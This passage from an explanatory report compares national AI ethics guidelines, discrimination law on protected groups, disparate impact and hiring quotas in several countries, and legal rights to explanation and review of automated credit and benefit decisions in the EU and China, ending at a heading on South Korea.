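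American organizations had issued 20 of the documents, British ones 14, and EU institutions and member states 19. Japan supplied four, and India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates one each. China, Africa and South America supplied none, except through international bodies, so the convergence Jobin and colleagues found was mostly among rich countries. Their search method partly explains these gaps. All six Google search phrases were in English, and they accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. They also stopped searching on 23 April 2019, about a month before a group of Beijing institutions published the best-known early Chinese principles.

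The categories were broad, too. "Justice and fairness" covered equality, diversity and freedom from bias, as well as access, appeal and redress. A document counted towards the 68 whether it recommended more varied training data or a right of appeal, although a company could easily provide one without the other. Redress would fit just as well under accountability as Bovens defines it, so the coders also had to decide where to separate justice from accountability.

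When Jobin and colleagues read the passages closely, they found much less agreement. Few documents defined responsibility or accountability. Some made developers responsible, and others named designers, institutions or the whole industry. The British software company Sage thought that people should hold AI itself accountable, somewhat as they do one another. A research council, also British, thought that only humans could be responsible, so national culture can't explain this disagreement.

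The type of organization may matter as much as the country. Companies wrote about fairness and bias much more than about discrimination, while data protection offices especially favored audits. Organizations that wanted people to be able to challenge decisions included Google, an Australian government department, and NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2022) repeated the exercise with 200 hand-coded documents from 37 countries. Fairness appeared in about three quarters of them and accountability in about two thirds, though the documents again defined these terms differently. The study covered texts in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. Including Spanish and Portuguese made it easier to cover Latin America, but about two thirds of the documents still came from Western Europe and North America. A Chinese or Arabic text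 could be included only if someone had translated it. The larger sample therefore confirms the earlier result but does little to correct its main weakness.

### Newer and wider comparisons

Many other governments have since published AI strategies, and according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, emerging economies produced more than half of the national strategies adopted in 2024. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares 74 national strategies and finds support for ethical AI use in 68 of them, nearly as many as the 71 that support AI research. Such broad agreement is easy to reach, since a government can favour ethical AI without making any specific decisions. Strategies differ more in their priorities. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes a text analysis in which governments combined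 their aims in more ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models would suggest.

For the widest recent comparison, the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) addressed the language problem by recruiting researchers in 135 countries who worked in their own languages. They assessed 376 government frameworks. Countries in the Global South now have frameworks on an average of 4.7 of the index's 17 policy topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition, while countries in the Global North average 11.1, up from 8.2. Most of the Southern coverage is non-binding.

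These figures measure how far each country has adopted a particular list of topics. Adams and colleagues based their list on human rights and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and it includes gender equality, transparency and access to redress. A government that organized its policy around family harmony or duties to ancestors would not score higher for it. The gap between North and South is therefore good evidence that policymaking is unequal, but we can infer little from it about whether Southern governments would have chosen a different list.

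### Fairness and accountability in four sets of texts

The counts can't show what the words mean to the people who use them, so it helps to compare the wording of a few influential texts.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Its 38 members and eight other countries have endorsed them. Fairness is one of several values listed in a principle on the rule of law, "human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither the OECD nor the other bodies it discusses chose a criterion of fairness. The OECD also makes organizations and individuals answerable for the proper functioning of their systems, "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of the art", but does not specify whom they must answer to.

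The European Commission's expert group was more specific in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which divide fairness into two parts. The substantive part is an "equal and just distribution of both benefits and costs" and freedom from unfair bias. The procedural part is the ability to contest a decision and seek redress. For accountability, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) quotes the group's checklist for applying the guidelines. Those responsible "must be able to explain their aims, motivations, and reasons", and the checklist links this duty to outside audits and to redress for people harmed by a system. This comes close to Bovens's definition, although the guidelines themselves carry no penalties.

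In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with leading universities and companies. Under the principles, developers should make a system "as fair as possible" by reducing discrimination and bias, and more "traceable, auditable and accountable". The principles use "accountable" to describe the system itself, whereas Bovens applies the word to whoever must answer for it.

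A Chinese government expert committee went further in its 2021 ethical norms. It made humans ultimately responsible, told them to practise self-discipline at every stage, and forbade them to evade investigation. Fairness in these norms largely means sharing the benefits of AI across society and helping vulnerable people, for instance by giving them an alternative when an AI service does not suit them. Under the Beijing principles, developers should also obtain informed consent, so the Chinese texts are not simply collectivist.

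The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy's main concern about bias is that developers outside Africa train systems on data that leave out African people and languages. It treats fairness largely as a matter of including women, young people and rural communities within Africa, and including Africa itself in the AI economy. For accountability, it relies mainly on national governments to build laws and institutions that most still lack.

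The employer from the first section could not use these texts to decide how to divide the 60 jobs, since all three splits could pass as fair under any of them. The texts would be more useful to an applicant rejected by the hiring software. She could cite the European guidelines to demand a review, or the 2021 Chinese norms to ask for another kind of test if she could not manage the computer games. She could use the African strategy to ask whether the developer had tested the games on anyone like her. One employer could grant all three requests, so the texts differ in emphasis more than they conflict.

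Some of the difference in emphasis may come from comparing different kinds of document. The African text is a plan for economic development, and the European one is an ethical code. The European Commission also writes about investment and growth in its industrial plans.

### Borrowed wording and official authors

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, read the keywords of more than 100 frameworks, including ones from Baidu and Tencent, and found that they converged on fairness, accountability and several other themes. He also observed that many frameworks cite or echo one another, which makes the shared keywords weaker evidence of shared values than if each framework had been written independently. Younas sees these links as a sign that cultures are creating an ethics together, but it could equally be that officials save time by starting from an existing text.

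The G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa, based its AI principles on the OECD's. Both texts are among the 13 that Golpayegani and colleagues analysed, partly by hand and partly with software that groups sentences by topic. Another eight came from EU bodies. Treating the 13 texts as independent would therefore greatly overestimate how many people had thought the question through.

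Borrowing is still some evidence of agreement, because a government that strongly objected to a phrase could leave it out. But keeping the phrase commits a government to little when the text is not binding, and the government may want to look respectable to investors or donors. A keyword count also cannot show whether a borrower has changed the meaning. Younas suggests that fairness may enter a framework as equity, as Confucian harmony or as divine justice, but the count would be the same if every drafter had simply copied the word. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports such a shift in meaning among its participants, who read transparency as a basis for trust and accountability, not only as access to information.

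The people who write these guidelines are also a small group. Adams and colleagues found that only 36 of the 135 countries they studied had working arrangements for civil society organizations to take part in AI governance. In most countries, then, a guideline records what officials and their advisers were willing to publish, and is weak evidence of what the public believes.

### What states agreed to at UNESCO

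UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the organization's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, has the best claim to worldwide agreement. The United States was not a member at the time, having left in 2018 and returned in 2023. Golpayegani and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they call the Recommendation the only international AI document on which all recognized countries reached consensus.

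UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics goes beyond the OECD's principles in some respects. Its section on fairness gives technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced", so fairness applies between countries as well as between, for example, job applicants. One of its values is based on the idea that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which defenders of Ubuntu or Confucian ethics would recognize. States with very different traditions were evidently able to accept this relational language alongside human rights, so the two can at least coexist in a written agreement.

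Consensus documents often succeed because each government can interpret the wording in its own way, and UNESCO asks its members to apply its recommendation voluntarily. The recommendation leaves little room for interpretation when it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but agreeing to the text did not settle what states would do. Adams and colleagues later looked for government use of AI in a wider set of "unacceptable risk" categories, which include social scoring and biometric surveillance. They found credible evidence of it in 35 of 135 countries, including China, India, France and Germany. The true number may be higher, since abuses are harder to document where the press and civil society are weak.

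### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments outside the West have had chances to say what they find missing from this consensus, including at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Most of those quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) talked about access to the technology or a say in the rules. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, warned that the digital divide must not become "an intelligence divide" and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules because AI will affect them all.

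They disagreed about what those rules should be. President Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". It is hard to find a common policy in these positions, let alone a common non-Western ethics.

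Civil society groups had made a more explicitly moral case in July, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Joint statement* by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance (2026) argued that poorer countries supply minerals, energy and badly paid labour for AI while a few American and Chinese companies take the profits. It called for publicly owned computing power on a global scale and for AI to be covered by a principle from climate agreements, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that have done more damage, or can afford more, must do more.

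This is a claim about fairness between countries, which the four metrics do not address. The concept is familiar in the West, where philosophers have argued for decades about what rich countries owe poor ones. The disagreement is mostly over who owes what to whom, and an American who cares about global justice could sign the July statement without adopting a new moral framework.

The speeches are limited evidence. Jahangir and Hendrix selected short extracts from eleven governments, including wealthy Japan and South Korea. Leaders speak at the UN to press their countries' interests, and few would spend that time explaining a concept of personhood, whatever their tradition. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, came closest to defending differences between countries when he claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and strategies. But he based this right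 on "national goals and priorities", which a government can invoke whether or not its citizens share them.

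## Discrimination law: which groups are protected and when quotas are fair

The employer with 60 jobs to fill can decide for itself what "fair" means under a voluntary guideline, but a court may decide under discrimination law. Laws differ mainly on four points: which groups they protect, whether unintended harm counts, whether employers may use quotas, and whether employers may record who belongs to which group. The table summarizes these points for hiring in five legal systems. France also applies EU law, so its row mainly shows what French law adds.

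| | Protected groups | Unintended harm | Quotas | Data on group membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin; age and disability under other acts | Unlawful unless justified, but federal agencies are abandoning the rule | Mostly forbidden | Larger employers report race and sex; the government has proposed ending this |
| European Union | Sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Unlawful unless justified | Tie-breaks allowed, automatic preference forbidden | Restricted, with an exception for correcting bias in AI |
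| France | EU groups and many more, including surname and place of residence | As in the EU | For sex on company boards and for disability, never for race | Racial classification almost always forbidden |
| India | Religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth and others, mainly against the state | Unlawful under a 2021 ruling | Extensive in public posts | Caste certificates needed for reserved posts |
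| South Africa | Open-ended list, including race, culture and language | Unlawful unless fair | Targets required, rigid quotas forbidden | Larger employers must report race and sex |

### Which groups the law protects

The main American employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, protects everyone on the grounds it lists, so a white man can sue under it just as a Black woman can. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list, which includes language, social origin, property and birth (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*). EU employment directives cover fewer grounds, but member states can add others. France has added place of residence, which matters because an employer who never records race can still turn away applicants from suburbs where many immigrants live.

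India's Constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste. No general statute extends this ban to private employers, although separate acts cover sex, disability and some other grounds. An applicant rejected by software because of caste therefore has weaker protection if the employer is a private company than if it is a ministry. American federal law doesn't mention caste. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, and California's governor vetoed a similar state bill that year, arguing that existing categories already covered caste.

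South Africa's affirmative-action law defines "black people" as Africans, Coloureds and Indians, and in 2008 a court ruled that Chinese South Africans qualified too. "Coloured" is the official term for a community of mostly mixed ancestry that has no equivalent in the American categories.

### When nobody intended the harm

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school diploma and intelligence tests for better-paid jobs, which kept out most Black employees, and it could not show that the requirements were related to job performance.

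As the law firm Ogletree explains, a claim under Title VII has three steps. First, the worker identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

The four-fifths rule is relevant only to the first step. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 80% as evidence of a problem (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) shows how crude this is. A large firm that selects 3,200 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men passes with exactly 80%, while a small firm that selects three of ten women and four of ten men fails with 75%. Yet only the small firm's gap could easily be chance,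 which is one reason American courts prefer tests of statistical significance.

#### The federal retreat

The Trump administration began to abandon disparate impact in April 2025. According to Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, the president directed agencies to repeal or amend their regulations on it and to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organizations that receive federal money, and four other departments had done the same by early July 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed later that month. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

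The most important step for hiring came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department announced its opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that the practice directly caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the commission's hiring guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, has since gone to the White House for review.

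Congress has not changed Title VII. Ogletree points out that workers can still sue, that many states enforce their own laws, and that courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. Federal agencies also say they may use the same statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the commission from 2021 to 2025, rejects the opinion in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race, so it does not make employers favour anyone. This is a good answer to the claim that the statute requires preferences, but a weaker one to the claim about pressure, since an employer who fears a lawsuit might quietly adjust its hiring to keep the ratio above 80%. Neither side has established how many employers do this.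 The two sides share a country, a legal tradition and a statute, so their disagreement about fairness can't be a difference between national cultures.

#### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Griggs also influenced European law. According to Kirat and colleagues, British politicians learned of the decision on a visit to the United States, and Britain included indirect discrimination in its Sex Discrimination Act of 1975. EU law now distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm, which excludes most women. Such a rule is lawful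 only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Kirat and colleagues report that claimants in Europe, unlike those in the United States, don't have to isolate the exact practice that caused the disparity. European judges have also protected part-time workers, most of whom are women, while American courts have refused to apply disparate impact to them. Most of the European case law concerns equal pay for women and men, whereas American cases centre on race.

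Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that no metric can replace a European judge's judgment. The judge has to decide who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the harm is, how large a gap is too large, and which evidence to admit. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality". Legislators deliberately left these questions open so that courts could consider the type of harm and each country's history. Software needs the answers in advance, so a developer who writes them into code takes over decisions that belong to the court.

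Wachter and colleagues also see a danger in this flexibility. A company can choose whichever metric makes its system look best, and rejected applicants may never find out that the software put them at a disadvantage. They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for the court. It compares two shares:

- D = rejected members of the protected group / everyone rejected
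- A = accepted members of the protected group / everyone accepted

If D is larger than A, there is a disparity. The analyst then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the 48 and 12 split from the first section, which satisfied equal opportunity, group B makes up 20% of the people hired (12 of 60) but 37% of those rejected (88 of 240), so there is a disparity. Among qualified applicants, B makes up 20% of those hired and 20% of those rejected (13 of 65), so the disparity disappears. The judge would still have to decide whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is a legitimate basis for the comparison.

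The argument is convincing but slightly overstates the contrast with America, where judges also have to decide whether an employer has justified a disparity. Kirat and colleagues similarly criticize computer scientists for modelling an idealized version of disparate impact that ignores how American courts apply it.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested the statistic by training models with a demographic-parity constraint on three standard datasets. The constraint worked differently on each, and they concluded that whether a system is lawful depends on the case and the justification. The datasets are all American and cover criminal defendants in Florida, census respondents and law students.

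#### The Indian army case

India's Supreme Court recognized indirect discrimination under the Constitution in *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021). An earlier ruling had required the army to consider women officers for permanent careers. The army held them to a medical standard that men had met in their fifth or tenth year of service, although many of the women were by then much older. It also relied on old annual reports, which superiors had little reason to write carefully when women could not have permanent careers.

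The Court found that these criteria discriminated against the women even though the army had applied them neutrally. It adopted a two-step test from a Canadian case, *Fraser v. Canada*. A judge first asks whether a rule disproportionately affects one group, then whether it reinforces or worsens that group's existing disadvantage. The four-fifths rule has no equivalent of the second step. The annual reports pose the same problem as hiring software that learns from an employer's past choices.

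### When quotas are fair

American employers have little room for quotas. In *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to rescind its guidance on such plans. According to FindLaw, former officials warned that this exposes employers to more legal risk, although the Court has not overturned either case.

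An employer can also break the law by trying to avoid a disparity. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had passed at about twice the rate of Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Congress had already banned employers from using different pass marks by race or sex in 1991. A developer who reaches demographic parity by lowering group B's pass mark may therefore break American law, even though the goal resembles an American rule.

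The EU's Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995). Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a preference for equally qualified women if the employer considers each male candidate's circumstances.

France goes further for sex and disability, where it uses quotas. Employers with 20 or more staff must fill 6% of their jobs with disabled people or pay a contribution, and a 2011 law requires at least 40% of each sex on the boards of large companies. The Constitutional Council had struck down board quotas for women in 2006, but parliament amended the Constitution in 2008 to permit them. No such amendment exists for race, and the Constitution guarantees equality "without distinction of origin, race or religion".

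#### Ambedkar's case for reservation

B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's Constitution, came from a caste that others treated as untouchable. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), he argued that open competition between people with unequal education, family connections and inherited wealth selects the privileged instead of the able. He concluded that a society that wants the most from its members should make them as equal as possible at the start. In the hiring example, this means asking why only a quarter of group B is qualified before treating that share as neutral.

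In the Constituent Assembly in 1948, Ambedkar defended reservation as a compromise between equal opportunity for every citizen and the claims of communities that had been shut out of government. He therefore argued that reserved posts had to be a minority. If the state reserved 70% of posts, he said, the remaining 30% would not give everyone else an equal opportunity.

India's Supreme Court set a general ceiling of 50% on quotas in 1992. The central government reserves 15% of its posts for Scheduled Castes (the formerly untouchable castes), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for other disadvantaged classes. A constitutional amendment in 2019 added 10% for poorer people outside these groups, which took the total above the ceiling. The Court upheld the amendment in 2022 by three votes to two.

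Critics object that reservation passes over candidates with higher scores, keeps caste identities alive, and mostly helps the better-off families within each group. Ambedkar's argument answers the first objection by questioning what the scores measure, but it is less useful against the third. The courts have tried to address the third by excluding wealthier families from the 27% quota and, since 2024, by letting states divide the Scheduled Castes so that the worst-off members get their own share.

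#### Two ways to fill 15 reserved places

Suppose the employer is an Indian government department that reserves 15 of its 60 jobs for group B. As before, 100 applicants from A and 25 from B are qualified. Assume that the department ranks them by merit and that one in five people at every level of the ranking comes from B.

If B is a caste group, the department first fills the 45 open places from the top of the ranking, which admits 36 people from A and nine from B. It then gives the 15 reserved places to the next-highest-ranked members of B, so the final totals are 36 from A and 24 from B. The nine who won open places do not count towards the quota, so B keeps all 15 reserved places.

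If B is women, the department starts with the top 60 people, 48 men and 12 women. This is three women short of 15, so three more women replace the three lowest-ranked men, making 45 men and 15 women. If the top 60 had already included 15 women, the department would have changed nothing. The Supreme Court explained both methods in *Rajesh Kumar Daria v. Rajasthan Public Service Commission* (2007). States often combine them by reserving places for women within each caste category.

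| Rule | Jobs for A | Jobs for B | Share of applicants chosen (A / B) | Share of qualified applicants chosen (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caste reservation | 36 | 24 | 18% / 24% | 36% / 96% |
| Reservation for women | 45 | 15 | 22.5% / 15% | 45% / 60% |

Neither result satisfies any of the four fairness metrics. Both also fail the four-fifths rule, so an American auditor would flag the first as unfair to A, with a ratio of 75%, and the second as unfair to B, with a ratio of 67%. Programmers can also easily miss the difference between the methods. Telling the system to select "at least 15 people from group B" implements the rule for women, and using it for caste would give B nine fewer jobs.

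South Africa's Employment Equity Act requires larger employers to set numerical goals for black people, women and disabled people, but excludes quotas. An employer could aim to give 15 places to group B but could not refuse to consider anyone from group A for them. In 2025 the government set targets for each sector of the economy, and the Democratic Alliance, a party in the governing coalition, challenged the new system in court.

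### Recording who belongs to which group

An employer can't calculate any of these ratios without knowing who belongs to each group. South African law requires larger employers to report the race and sex of their workers. An Indian applicant needs a caste certificate to claim a reserved post. India's government has announced that the 2027 census will count every caste, which no census has fully done since 1931.

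Larger American employers have had to report the race and sex of their workers every year since 1966. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to end this requirement. The commission argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may even promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Employers must keep reporting until the commission issues a final rule, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

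France has a similar debate over racial data. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not classify people by race or ethnic origin. Storing data on someone's racial origin without their express consent is also a crime, with a few exceptions. Supporters of these limits fear that official categories would harden divisions, and some recall that the wartime Vichy government registered Jews. Critics reply that the state can't correct disparities without measuring them.

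French rules allow some research on discrimination by origin. Researchers can ask where someone's parents were born, as the large national survey *Trajectoires et Origines* does. Campaigners and researchers also send employers matched applications that differ only in the name, and French courts accept such tests as evidence. A developer could run the same check on hiring software by changing the names on a set of CVs. This would show whether the software reacts to names, but not whether people of different origins get jobs at different rates.

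EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion and health as sensitive, but not sex or age, so a European employer can audit its software for bias against women much more easily than for bias against ethnic minorities. The new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act narrows this gap by letting developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* reports that legislators adopted the package of amendments containing this article on 8 July 2026, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms that the package took effect on 27 July.

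Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the processing must be strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymized data must be inadequate for the purpose. The developer must also limit re-use of the data, secure them, and delete them after correcting the bias. The law firm DLA Piper adds that developers must meet all the safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the permission also extends to companies that develop or use other AI systems.

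It is unclear how much this will change in France. EU regulations normally override national statutes, but the Constitutional Council based its 2007 ruling on the Constitution. And although Article 4a permits companies to process sensitive data, most French employers have never asked applicants about their race, so they may have no racial data to process.

### How American legal terms entered fairness research

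Kirat and colleagues observe that most research on fairness in machine learning is American or influenced by American work, and that researchers usually assume an American legal setting without saying so. In that setting, the state recognizes racial groups in its statistics, and disparate impact is an established legal concept.

The vocabulary makes the influence easy to trace. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues gave computer scientists a formal definition of disparate impact based on the four-fifths rule. With S standing for an applicant's group and Ŷ = 1 for selection, as before, a system has disparate impact if

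P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) ≤ 0.8

where B is the protected group. The formula contains the first step of an American claim but omits the employer's justification and the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Two years later a team at a Max Planck Institute in Germany called errors that fall unequally on different groups "disparate mistreatment", after the two American terms. IBM's widely used fairness toolkit also has a function named "disparate impact".

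The formula also simplifies American law by letting S stand for any characteristic. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) criticizes papers that define the protected attribute as "race or gender" and then treat the two alike. American constitutional law sets a different standard for each, as *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2025) explains. A government that classifies people by race needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means. To classify by sex it needs an important interest, and to classify by age it needs only a rational connection to a legitimate one. States also disagree about how to apply this to software. Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved the use of sex in a tool that predicts reoffending, while New Jersey forbids pretrial release recommendations that discriminate by gender.

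A tool built on the formula can be useless abroad. The employer in the first section had no racial data in France, and its categories missed caste in India. In the Indian government department, acting on the tool's result would be unlawful. Caste reservation gave A 36 jobs and B 24, a ratio of 75%. Moving one job from B to A would raise the ratio to just over 80% and satisfy the audit, but leave the department one short of the 15 places it must reserve.

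The American origin of disparate impact is not, on its own, a good reason to reject it. Britain borrowed the concept from the United States, and the Indian Supreme Court discussed Griggs in the army case before choosing the Canadian test. Judges and legislators in each country could adapt the idea to local law and still ask whether the employer had a good reason. Someone who installs a fairness toolkit gets the 80% threshold without that question, and the American government may soon withdraw the threshold.

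## Accountability in law: who must answer for an AI decision, and to whom

Discrimination law may not help the woman who wanted a loan for a delivery van, because few countries forbid banks to treat applicants worse for the debts of their relatives and neighbours. She may still want to know why the bank refused her and to make somebody reconsider. For the bank to be accountable in Bovens's sense, she needs a forum with power over it. Her options depend on where she lives and, in some countries, on whether she was refused a loan or a public benefit.

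### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. For example, a bank that relies on a contract or consent must let an applicant request human intervention, express her views and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". France had already restricted automated decisions in its 1978 data protection law.

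For years it was unclear who owed a rejected loan applicant an explanation of her credit score, because many lenders buy their scores from credit agencies. In Germany, a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Those clients generally could not have explained the score, because they did not have these details either.

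The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The credit agency must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions and give the applicant an explanation. OQ had first complained to the regional data protection commissioner, who sided with SCHUFA, and the Court confirmed that judges can fully review a commissioner's decision. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

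A second case settled what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her score was actually good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

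The bank could easily meet this standard in the van case. It could tell the applicant that her own record puts her at 6%, that her relatives' and neighbours' records raise this to 12%, and that it refuses anyone above 10%. She would then know what to contest, and the bank would not have disclosed any one person's debts. But neither ruling obliges the bank to stop using her relatives' and neighbours' records. German law goes a little further and forbids lenders to rely on scores calculated only from addresses. The bank's model would still be allowed because it also uses her own history.

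#### The AI Act and its delays

The bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee genuinely reconsider each score, since the decision would no longer be solely automated. The EU's AI Act covers this situation. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring and decisions on public benefits count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

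It is unclear whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. A consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For credit and benefits, they now apply from 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

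Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules don't apply to a high-risk system already in use by the starting date unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Tech Policy Press calls the exemption a structural gap in the law. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise some of these systems.

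The Commission also wanted to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the current prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states removed the change from an early compromise draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed their position on the whole package in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the European Parliament come next. For now, the original Article 22 applies.

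Since 20 November 2026, EU rules on consumer credit have also required lenders to offer an explanation and human review when they assess borrowers automatically. These rules would not cover a loan for a delivery van, because they protect only people who borrow for private purposes.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives the applicant rights similar to the European ones. Under Article 24, she can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects her interests, and she can reject a decision made solely by automated means. If the bank refuses her request, she can sue. The article also forbids companies to use automated decisions to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such clause. China's was a response to public anger in China at online platforms that charged loyal customers more than new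 ones.

Foreign accounts of Chinese AI law often focus on its register of algorithms. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilize people has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing covers the algorithm's type, its use and the company's own safety assessment. A news app clearly has to file. A bank's internal loan model probably does not, because the duty depends on influence over the public rather than the harm a decision can do to one person. The register is therefore a better guide to what the Chinese state wants to supervise than to what happens to a rejected borrower.

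Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, people can sue an agency that refuses them a minimum living allowance. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so this right offers less protection when the defendant is a powerful part of the state.

### South Korea

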